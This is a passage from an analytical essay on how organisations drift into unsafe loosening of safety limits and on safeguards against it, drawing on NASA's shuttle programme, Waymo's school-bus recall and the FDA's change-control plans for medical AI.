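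One researcher coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven themes. These included production pressure, leadership, a lack of negative consequences, and *risk normalisation*, the review's term for people becoming less sensitive to a danger around them. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers and risk normalisation in only three. Risk normalisation appeared in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries.

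These counts reflect what researchers write about, which is not necessarily what causes accidents. The review counted 21 studies that relied on secondary data and another seven that were case studies. Many were conceptual articles with no new observations. Sedlar and colleagues did not use a formal quality-assessment tool because they thought such tools unsuited to conceptual work. They describe their model as preliminary and untested.

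The review also included only papers that discussed normalisation of deviance or of risk, so their authors had usually found the idea useful already. A lack of negative consequences is also part of the usual definition. For both reasons, finding such a lack often in these papers does little to show that it leads to disaster.

A few studies are more informative because researchers watched or questioned people who were still doing the work. In a study of Australian railways, drivers had come to interpret signals in ways that let trains run faster, and on some journeys they routinely drove from one caution signal to the next. Experienced pilots told other researchers that they had become used to flying in bad weather. These studies are good evidence that people get used to danger without first having an accident, but they don't show how often the habit leads to one.

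### The objection from hindsight

Most of the famous cases were studied because they ended in disaster, and researchers looking back found small steps, missed warnings and commercial pressure. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes researchers who found that near misses had preceded "every disaster and business crisis we studied". But the same warning signs may also have preceded thousands of uneventful years elsewhere. Airlines regularly lengthen maintenance intervals when inspections find little wear, and most extensions cause no accident.

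A reviewer needs to know how often a pattern that looks like drift leads to disaster, but the case studies show how often the pattern came before the disasters that happened. Suppose that 1,000 organisations loosen a limit and ten of them later have a disaster, nine after showing the pattern. If half of the other 990 also show it, then nine of the 504 organisations with the pattern have a disaster. Their risk is 1.8 per cent, less than twice the average of 1 per cent. If only one in 20 of the 990 shows the pattern, the risk is about 15 per cent. The disasters are identical in both examples, so studying them more closely would not reveal which example is closer to the truth.

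Research on high-reliability organisations has the opposite weakness, because researchers chose organisations with good records. Those organisations train hard and encourage people to report errors, but some organisations that later have accidents may do the same. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of dangerous near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

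One reply is that case studies can show how something happens without showing how common it is. Vaughan worked largely from documents written before Challenger's launch, so the waivers and flight reviews she describes are not products of hindsight. This is a fair defence of her explanation of that accident, but it doesn't make the explanation a method for forecasting.

The experiments are better evidence because their results do not depend on choosing cases that ended badly. Dillon and Tinsley decided which participants would read about a near miss. The airline and NASA studies also cover years of operation in which most flights ended safely. Together, the experiments and studies make it likely that good luck leads people to accept more risk, and that organisations overlook some near misses. They do not show how often this makes a particular limit unsafe.

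A weak warning may still be worth heeding if the precaution takes little time or money. Even in the less favourable example above, a 1.8 per cent chance of disaster would justify spending an afternoon rereading the original requirement, though it might not justify closing an airline.

To answer the objection properly, researchers would need a record of many decisions to loosen a limit, including those that worked out well. They could remove everything written after each decision, ask reviewers who did not know the outcome to judge whether it looked like drift, and then compare those judgements with what followed. Disasters are too rare to be the main measure. If one loosened limit in 1,000 led to a disaster, 10,000 decisions would yield only about ten disasters. Precursor scores, like those the nuclear regulator calculates, would provide far more data. Aviation and nuclear regulators probably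 hold many of the records already, because operators need their permission to loosen a limit.

### Tests a reviewer can apply

The error rate of any test for drift will remain unknown until someone does such a study. Even before the outcome is known, though, a reviewer can distinguish better decisions from worse ones by asking some questions.

The most useful question to ask about a revised limit is what the operator has learned, since setting the old one, about how the system fails. More safe trips are a poor answer unless there are enough of them to support the new limit statistically. An experiment that could have produced evidence against the change is a much better answer. Thiokol's 1984 test of a damaged O-ring was such an experiment, but from January 1985 it no longer covered the failure engineers were seeing. Reviewers should therefore ask the question again after each new kind of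 anomaly, even if the limit has not changed.

They should also compare the proposed limit with the original limit as well as the current one. Ten modest increases of 20 per cent would together make a maintenance interval more than six times as long. Alaska Airlines' lubrication interval grew at least sevenfold. When the total increase is large, the operator needs evidence for all of it. The new limit may still be right, since the first one may have been a cautious guess. But if each extension was justified only by the safe use of the one before, nobody may ever have tested the change as a whole.

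Another test is whether the operator gives evidence for tightening a limit the same weight as evidence for loosening it. In the ETOPS programme, the FAA used engine shutdown rates to support longer diversions and could use the same rates to shorten them. With the O-rings, managers treated shallow erosion as support for their predicted maximum but explained away the nozzle ring that exceeded it. Counting how often a limit has been loosened or tightened is a cruder test, because an operator that starts cautiously should expect to loosen more often than it tightens. Reviewers can ask the operator to state in advance which result would make it tighten the limit, then check whether it does so if that result occurs.

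Finally, a reviewer can compare the dates of the evidence with the dates of the decisions. In 2002, the shuttle's managers postponed the deadline for explaining the foam loss so that the investigation would fit the schedule, whereas in 2005 they delayed a launch to install a heater. Commercial pressure alone is a weak reason for suspicion, because operators rarely ask for a looser limit unless they have a use for it. But if an operator refused a change in March and approves it in June, it should be able to name something it learned in between, because a closer deadline does not strengthen the case for the change.

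## Safeguards against unjustified loosening

Safeguards require someone to ask a reviewer's questions at a set time. They also give the answers some force, because the questions do little good if managers can ignore the answers. NASA is a good test case because, after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, it knew which mistakes it was trying not to repeat. It spent two and a half years and at least $1.5 billion preparing for the next shuttle flight, which launched in July 2005. A year later it launched another shuttle over the written objections of its chief engineer and its head of safety.

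### Stopping rules fixed in advance

A stopping rule is a commitment, written before the operator sees any results, to halt operations if a specified result occurs. This makes it harder for managers to see a bad result and then decide it is acceptable. The safety limits at nuclear plants are a strong version, because an operator that crosses one cannot restart without the regulator's permission.

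Managers can get around a rule if they are free to reinterpret it. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), seven members of the Task Group, writing separately about what they had seen, give an example from the months before the 2005 launch. NASA's engineers had calculated the ratio of the impacts the orbiter could survive to those they expected from debris. At a ratio of 1.0, it would only just survive. In February 2005, worst-case assumptions gave ratios below 1.0 in almost every case. The next day, managers heard that the programme would use best estimates for those cases instead.

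The rules used at a review in April classed a risk as "infrequent" if its best estimate was below 1.5, and as "remote", the safer category, otherwise. One joint on the tank had a best estimate of 1.1. Some people at the review wanted to call the risk remote anyway because they thought they understood the problem. Programme managers then announced that 1.5 was a guideline and not a rule.

Using best estimates was defensible, since the worst-case method combined several safety factors and extreme conditions that were unlikely to occur together. But managers should have decided whether to use them before seeing the scores. When the Task Group asked whether the final results might lead to changes in the tank, it heard that NASA was revising the models "so we don't have to change the tank". NASA dropped the ratio only after its new administrator, Michael Griffin, ordered a different analysis.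 A stronger rule would have named the person who could change the threshold and barred changes during a review.

### Error budgets

Companies that run online services often use a stopping rule called an *error budget*, which Google's engineers popularised. Suppose a company promises that its service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service can be down for 43.2 of them. If a faulty software release takes it down for 20 minutes, the team has 23.2 minutes left. The team can release as often as it likes while some of the budget remains. Once it has used up the budget, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

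Agreeing on a limit for total outages settles in advance the argument between people who want new features and people who want stability. Small outages are common enough for a month's data to reveal a problem. Such a limit is reasonable because engineers can usually reverse a bad release within minutes, and users who lose a service for a while can come back later.

An error budget is a poor way to control rare catastrophes. Suppose NASA had allowed itself one lost shuttle in every 100 flights. After 24 safe flights it would have used none of that budget, which would have looked like permission to launch more often. The loss of Challenger would then have used up the entire budget, and no later run of safe flights could have made up for the deaths.

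The operator of a dangerous system could instead set a budget for precursors, such as the loss of a piece of foam above a certain weight. The limits on engine shutdowns for twin-engine airliners work similarly. But this only helps if the operator already knows which small events can lead to an accident. The operator also needs a separate rule for stopping operations after a single serious event, however much of the budget remains.

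### Waivers that expire and a running total

Expiry dates stop temporary exceptions from becoming permanent, and the space shuttle programme needed them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items whose failure, alone or together with a backup's, could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than 36 per cent of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

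Managers can get around a waiver's expiry date by renewing the waiver automatically or by calling it something else. After years of criticism for having too many waivers, the shuttle programme became reluctant to add more. Crippen and colleagues describe a proposal to permanently waive a new debris limit for the external tank. When this proved controversial, somebody suggested adding an "exception" to the main requirement so that no waiver would be necessary. The programme's documents contained 11 definitions of "waiver", seven of "deviation" and five of "exception". Expiry dates work only if they apply to every departure from a requirement, whatever its name.

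A running total of departures also guards against judging each one separately and never considering the combined risk, which a manager might not want to accept even if each risk were reasonable alone. If each of the 3,233 waivers had added a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per flight, together they would have added about 0.3 per cent. At one in 100,000 each, the total would have been about 3 per cent, more than the shuttle's actual rate of two losses in 113 flights.

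A total of the risks accepted under waivers depends on accurate records and estimates. NASA's problem database included foam strikes only if managers had declared them In-Flight Anomalies, so it understated the trend. Nobody in the programme's management was responsible for assessing the risk of the whole shuttle. In 2005 the programme did list its remaining risks, but its only stated reason for accepting one possible source of foam debris was "Acceptable Risk". Adding up individual risks also leaves out dangers that arise when two departures from requirements interact. Even so, a rough total would have given managers a reason to ask which waivers they could retire.

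### Technical authority outside the schedule chain

A manager who must launch on time has a conflict of interest when deciding whether to waive a safety requirement. Under an independent technical authority, engineers who have their own budget and no responsibility for the schedule make that decision instead.

NASA needed independent safety oversight before the Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission found that the reliability staff at the centre managing the boosters reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch.

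In 1986 NASA created a safety office at its headquarters, but safety staff elsewhere still got their funding from the programmes they checked. By 2003 one manager was advising the shuttle programme on safety, representing both his space centre and headquarters, and running what was supposed to be an independent review of his own work.

After Columbia, the Board recommended an engineering authority funded directly by headquarters. Only this authority would be able to waive technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The Board's models included the US Navy's reactor programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and its submarine safety programme, in which managers could not alter requirements without outside approval. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently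 checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches the corporation was involved in failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector.

These records are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of independence. The Navy also trains its crews intensively and runs many similar reactors. The comparison of launch failures came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and military and commercial launches may differ in their rockets, budgets and payloads. NASA's history is stronger evidence. Reviewers repeatedly found that its safety staff lacked the independence to challenge a programme.

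Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) lists an independently funded authority among NASA's reforms, along with more central control of the shuttle and more training for mission managers. But after the 2005 flight, NASA moved the authority into its existing engineering organisations. NASA had also set up a separate engineering and safety centre for independent studies. The shuttle programme ignored a centre official's formal request for a pause to evaluate its debris models. The centre later took part in limited reviews but had no power to make anyone wait for them.

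### The foam loss of 2005

Discovery launched on 26 July 2005. After 127 seconds a piece of foam about 36 inches long and 11 inches wide came off the tank, according to NASA's *Return to Flight External Tank, ET-119*. It weighed about a pound, compared with 1.67 pounds for the piece that destroyed Columbia, and it missed the orbiter.

The foam came from a *PAL ramp*, a long wedge that shielded pipes and cables from the wind. NASA had not ranked the loss of this foam among the mission's top risks. The programme manager, Wayne Hale, told a conference that "we were lucky" and that "our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss" (*NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says*, 2005).

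Independent engineers might also have missed the danger if they had relied on the same explanation of why foam came off. A team in NASA's investigation found that the redesigns after Columbia had led to significant rework on the tank, and that the tank had some accidental damage. The safety improvements may therefore have contributed to the new problem.

NASA responded much better when foam broke off the shuttle's external tank in 2005 than it had after a similar loss in 2002. Its reforms had not prevented an unexpected and dangerous loss, but they made it harder to dismiss. New cameras recorded the loss, and the crew could inspect the heat shield in orbit. Managers did not fly the shuttle again for almost a year, and they removed the tank's two PAL ramps, which together contained 37 pounds of foam.

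### Written dissent and the launch of July 2006

Requiring written answers to dissent prevents objections from being lost as information moves up an organisation. An objector signs a statement, and whoever overrules the objection must record the reasons. Hale recalled that before the Columbia accident, people who did not understand the case for a launch might stay silent in the meeting and complain in the hall afterwards.

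The next flight tested the new openness. With the PAL ramps gone, engineers worried most about the ice/frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam that covered 37 metal brackets on the tank. The largest piece known to have broken off one weighed 0.09 pounds, but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, and that one breaking away at the worst time and place could cause catastrophic damage. The programme formally rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", and Discovery became the first shuttle to fly with a system in the "unacceptable risk" category.

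Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted against launching until NASA had redesigned the ramps. Both crossed out the words of agreement above their signatures on the flight certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. But both wrote that they would not appeal. They thought the foam could damage the vehicle too badly for it to land but did not threaten the crew, who could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. O'Connor considered the risk only just within the unacceptable range. He told reporters that he had voted no partly to make sure the decision went to the highest level (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*).

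*NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (SpaceRef, 2006) records Griffin's reasons for launching. He agreed that the crew could take refuge on the station, which could support them for about 82 days. NASA expected to be able to launch Atlantis to fetch them within about seven weeks of deciding to do so. He also argued that waiting would crowd more flights into the years before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, creating dangerous schedule pressure. NASA also had no better ramp ready. *Tank foam lost during shuttle wind tunnel test* (Harwood, 2006) reports that a redesigned ramp lost far more foam than the old one in a test that April.

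Griffin also disputed the "probable" rating, with the weaker argument that the ramps had not destroyed a shuttle in 114 flights. The rating referred to the chance of a catastrophe over roughly 100 flights. If "probable" meant a 50 per cent chance, the risk was about 0.7 per cent per flight, and there was a 45 per cent chance of completing 114 flights without such a loss. The clean record was therefore weak evidence against the engineers' rating. However, at the same rate the risk over three flights would have been about 2 per cent, which supports Griffin's case for flying a few times while engineers worked on a new design.

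The rescue plan also had a weakness, because Atlantis would have flown with the same type of ramp. NASA would have needed Atlantis just after learning that the ramps were more dangerous than managers had hoped. O'Connor acknowledged that NASA would have no time to change the design and would have to think hard before sending a second crew. Russian Soyuz capsules were another way to bring the first crew home.

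Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely. Spaceflight Now reports that the ice/frost ramps shed very little foam. The outcome is very weak evidence of whether the decision was sound, since even the pessimistic estimate above gave a better than 99 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe on that flight.

The process worked well at getting bad news to the person in charge. The objectors explained their position directly to Griffin, and the public could learn what each side thought. It worked less well as an independent check. Under the Board's plan, someone with no responsibility for the schedule would have controlled waivers and verified readiness. Griffin, who openly weighed the schedule, treated the chief engineer and head of safety as advisers. He also attended the review himself, so they had no separate appeal. This is reasonable to defend, because somebody has to weigh one danger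 against another, and O'Connor accepted that the administrator had the authority to do it. But NASA could have made the exception tighter by setting the number of flights it covered and the amount of foam loss that would end it.

Charles Camarda, who later criticised the Artemis II launch, lost his job as head of engineering at the Johnson Space Center days before the 2006 flight. He had praised colleagues for voicing doubts, according to Associated Press' *Shuttle Crew in Florida for Launch* (2006). Camarda said that he and the centre's director "did not see eye to eye on management style", and that he would still serve on the mission management team. The timing doesn't establish retaliation, but it could easily have discouraged other dissenters.

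### Confidential reporting

A confidential reporting system gives people who will not put their name to an objection another way to raise it. NASA had an anonymous system before the Columbia accident, yet the Board found that staff still struggled to get dissenting opinions to senior managers and seldom used the shuttle's hazard reports. Such a system can fail because people in a small team can guess who made a report, or because nobody acts on the reports.

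American aviation separates the people who receive safety reports from those who can punish the reporter. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports on behalf of the FAA and removed identifying details before sharing them. This can reveal hazards that nobody would otherwise report, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how often a problem occurs because reporting is voluntary.

Confidential reporting probably would not have saved Columbia. During its last flight, engineers discussed their fears in emails that never reached mission managers. They needed a quick route to someone who could order pictures of the wing, and a reporting system designed to find patterns over months would have been too slow.

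### Independent accident investigation

An organisation that investigates its own accident has an incentive to blame a broken part or a careless employee and leave everything else alone. Outside investigators can question the managers and test beliefs that staff take for granted. The Columbia Board fired foam at wing panels, a test that NASA had not thought necessary. It then examined NASA's organisation as well as the tank.

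Investigators usually cannot force anyone to follow their advice. The Rogers Commission asked for an independent safety office in 1986, congressional auditors found in 1990 that NASA still did not have an effective one, and another team reported the same problem in 1999. A follow-up body can at least show when advice has not been followed, as the Return to Flight Task Group did when it judged that NASA had not met the intent of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's recommendation on debris.

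Following every recommendation can also be a mistake. Crippen and colleagues argue that NASA promised to carry out all of the Board's recommendations before comparing them with other ways to make the shuttle safer. The Board had not weighed them against all the vehicle's other risks either, so some of the money spent on them might have done more good elsewhere.

### What the safeguards cost

The obvious drawback is delay, and planning for a short delay can make it worse. NASA went through 15 planned launch dates for its first flight after Columbia, most of them only months away when it set them, so engineers chose repairs they could finish quickly. To control ice on one of the tank's pipes, they first fitted a simple "drip lip" instead of a heater. Doubts about it persisted, and NASA eventually moved the shuttle back from the launch pad to install the heater. Staff said they would have chosen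 different solutions if they had known how long the shuttle would be grounded.

A strict stopping rule will also halt some safe operations. That may be acceptable when a mistake could kill people, but each needless shutdown makes the next one harder to defend. A two-level alarm, where the first level triggers an investigation and the second a halt, reduces needless shutdowns.

Rules that are too strict also encourage people to work around them. The shuttle's ban on debris was impossible to meet, and criticism of the number of waivers made it attractive to give exceptions new names. Even well-meaning managers may use a label for something other than its stated purpose. *Hale says no pressure due to 2010 shuttle deadline* (Harwood, 2006) reports that Hale said he had supported the "probable/catastrophic" rating mainly to bring the ramps to senior managers' attention. That helped in 2006, but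 if managers often used ratings this way, nobody could rely on them as estimates of risk. The Navy's submarine programme avoided much of this trouble by writing requirements that people could meet and granting few exceptions.

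## Limits for driverless vehicles and medical AI in use

The developer of a driverless car or a diagnostic program can change how its product behaves overnight by sending out new software, whereas NASA's safeguards mostly relied on the shuttle on the launch pad being the machine its engineers had reviewed. A software change that improves one behaviour can make another worse, as happened in 2025 at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature became a problem only after an August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, were wrongly classed as blocking it, and drove on while its stop signals were still active.

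Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles covered by the recall had the defect. Cars running the same software share its faults from the day they receive it, whereas two Comets built to the same drawings could have very different fatigue lives. The same software repair can also fix every car, and Waymo updated the whole fleet in 12 days.

A program can also become less safe without any change to its code. Roadworks and floods can create conditions that a car's developers did not test, and a hospital may buy a new scanner or start to admit different patients. An operator therefore has to monitor the conditions of use as well as the software.

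### Where a driverless car may drive

Engineers call the conditions in which a driverless car may operate its *operational design domain*. It can specify places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day, and it serves as a performance limit because the car should not carry passengers outside it. Developers usually widen it in steps. For example, Waymo began carrying employees on freeways in driverless cars in early 2024 and offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

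The developer's freedom to widen the domain depends on where it operates. California requires a permit that specifies the domain, and the state can withdraw that permit. It withdrew the permit of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian. In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless cars. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that from the end of May 2026 the state would require companies to obtain authorisation to carry passengers, which includes certifying in writing that their cars could obey traffic law.

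A company can restrict where and when its driverless cars operate much faster than it can rewrite their software. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into the water. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the company restricted service that day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

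Knowing when to remove such a restriction is harder. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June, after a software update. The April measures had apparently dealt with planned closures, but not with cars that failed to recognise a construction zone ahead or gave priority to avoiding something else.

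### Indicators and crash reports

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for developers to write a *safety case*, a set of claims, each backed by evidence, that together argue the product is acceptably safe. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds that test whether those claims remain true in service. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the developer has evidence that part of the argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

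Suppose a developer claims that its cars almost always stay stopped until a school bus turns off its signals. A suitable indicator would be the number of early departures per 10,000 encounters, with a threshold of one. If the fleet met 5,000 stopped buses a week, one early departure every two weeks would be just within the threshold. Three every two weeks would exceed it, and the developer would have to find out why.

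This is more informative than an overall safety score because it shows which claim failed. The developer can then repair the car, stop using it in the conditions that cause the failure, or rewrite the claim. Rewriting the claim is an obvious way to loosen a limit without good reason. UL 4600 leaves the thresholds largely to the developer, so an outside reviewer would need to see both the original threshold and the reason for any change.

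American law concentrates on crashes. An order first issued in 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, requires companies to report serious crashes involving driverless cars within days. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The order does not require a report when a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and NHTSA learned of the school-bus problem from the media.

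### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

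Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October its internal Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November and kept carrying passengers in the meantime.

The school district in Austin, Texas, thought this was too slow. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that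 its cars would obey the law.

Some of the cars may not yet have received the fix, so those five violations are weaker evidence against it than the district suggested, though they are good evidence that Waymo's assurance was premature.

Waymo refused to pause service. Travis Pickford of the district's police told the Texas Tribune that company officials had at first rejected the view that the cars threatened students when they met in November. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who ran NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it had stopped service during those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board, another internal body, decided on a recall on 2 December after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed the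 recall on 10 December, so the recall documented a completed repair and took no cars off the road.

The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 in Austin by mid-January, while Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports 23 there and nine in Atlanta. Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault in its recall. The company had probably fixed only one of several causes.

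The best-documented recurrence had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The November fix stopped cars from prioritizing keeping out of the way over staying stopped, which does not help if a person tells the car that there is no active school bus. Requiring cars to wait whenever their own sensors suggest a school bus is present might have prevented this incident, but would cause some needless delays.

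Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus illegally on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

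Both statements can be true. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, but nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become much less frequent. Austin's figures suggest that incidents did become less frequent. The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November and had issued 25 tickets by early March. The six additional tickets over roughly 13 school weeks amount to about one every two weeks, compared with three every two weeks before. At the earlier rate, the district would have expected about 20, and chance alone would very rarely produce as few as six.

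NHTSA has not published the figures needed to make the same comparison nationally. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator's filing treats the total as confidential, and that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Even a published total would miss some events. Cameras on the buses recorded Austin's violations, so a district without cameras may have had just as many without knowing it.

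Waymo itself decided at each stage that service could continue. Austin could not regulate the cars, and its police could only issue tickets, which the company paid on time. The NTSB can investigate and make recommendations but cannot enforce them, as Lung and Carlson (2026) point out in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but a car company does not need the agency's approval before changing software or continuing service.

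The decision to keep operating was weaker than Waymo's later decisions on floods and freeways, where it restricted service before it had a lasting fix. Stopping during the hours Austin wanted would have been expensive, since they covered both commuting peaks. But Waymo could have kept its cars away from the bus routes at those times while it installed the software and checked that it worked. No child was hurt in these incidents, but as with the shuttle's foam, the absence of harm is weak evidence of how close any of them came to an accident.

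### What a good crash record leaves out

Waymo tells its critics that its cars crash much less than human drivers do. Its published figures cover 127 million miles travelled without a human driver up to the end of September 2025. It calculated that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. A spokesperson told The Independent that they had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

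Differences this large are unlikely to result only from how they were measured, although the company chose the method. Human drivers do not report many of their minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate them, but serious crashes go unreported less often. Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles.

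Nearly all of those miles were on ordinary streets, so they provide little evidence about freeways, where Waymo found serious faults in 2026. They also combine many software versions. Vehicles running the release with the school-bus fault drove perhaps 18 million miles while it was in wide use. If the release caused no deaths over that distance, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, some 15 times the human average. The whole fleet could cover the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation in under three years, but no single version is likely to stay in service that long.

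None of the school-bus incidents was a crash, so they would not appear in the crash comparison. Pickford also told the Texas Tribune that human drivers who get a ticket tend not to repeat the offence, whereas Waymo's cars kept repeating it. A ticket does not fix a software fault, which remains until the company issues an update.

Comparisons with a human driver also depend on what the analyst holds constant. In Santa Monica, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is good evidence that the car reacted quickly, but a careful driver might have approached more slowly with children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is examining how the car was meant to behave around schools at those hours.

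### Medical software with changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more control over updates to medical AI. A manufacturer normally needs its authorisation to sell such a product, and needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This protects patients from careless updates but discourages improvements. In 2022 Congress allowed a compromise, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the FDA reviews certain future changes along with the product. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued its final guidance on the plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

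A plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The changes must keep the product within its intended use. For example, the maker of a program that detects collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on new images or make it work with another brand of X-ray machine. The maker could not use that plan to extend the program to diagnosing pneumonia.

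The manufacturer also has to set its pass marks in advance. For example, a plan might require 95 per cent confidence that the new version detects at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs. If the new version detects 465 of 500 cases in a test, or 93 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 91 to 95 per cent, and the version passes. With the same detection rate in only 200 cases, the interval would start at about 89.5 per cent, and the version would fail. A plan that gave a pass mark without the size of the test would therefore be much less demanding than it looked.

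If a new version misses the pass mark, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the update. Changing the plan generally requires another application.

A series of updates that each pass review can add up to a large decline in performance. Suppose each version may detect one percentage point fewer cases than the one before, because so small a difference hardly matters. After ten updates, a program's detection rate could fall from 93 to 83 per cent. The statisticians Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem, which they call *bio-creep*, in 2021 and found that some plausible approval policies were prone to it. The manufacturer can avoid it by comparing every update with the original version as well as the previous one, and a reviewer can look for drift in the same way.

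Another limitation is that the pass mark stops a bad update but not a version already in use that gets worse as patients or equipment change. To catch this decline, the manufacturer needs to monitor the product in hospitals and decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw or restrict the product.

### When medical AI gets worse in use

The best-known warning came in 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis model from the medical-records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts on 18 per cent of all patients. Epic has since overhauled it. The study showed that a model can perform much worse in a new hospital than its developer reported, but it did not show that Epic's model had got worse over time.

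To measure change over time, researchers must follow the same model. Another Michigan team followed one that predicted which patients would catch a dangerous gut infection in hospital. They measured the probability that it would rank a patient who later became infected above one who did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The figure was 0.778 on past records and 0.767 when the model ran live on 26,864 hospital stays in 2020 and 2021. Its estimates of each patient's risk worsened more. The team traced much of the gap to differences between the live data and the tidier records that researchers use. An operator could find such differences before relying on the model by running it for a few months without using its predictions in patient care.

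Vallijah Subasri and colleagues published a larger study in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. They simulated the use of a model that predicted deaths in hospital and looked for harmful changes in its input data. Such changes arose from differences between types of hospital, where patients had come from, and the Covid-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, retraining the model when monitoring detected a change worked better than leaving it alone.

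Monitoring the inputs can give a warning before patients' outcomes are known. But inputs can change harmlessly, so an alarm on every change would cause false alarms, as a badly chosen limit on anomaly counts does. The Toronto study was also a simulation on old records. In a working hospital, doctors act on a model's warnings, and if they save a patient whom it correctly identified as likely to die, the prediction looks wrong in the record.

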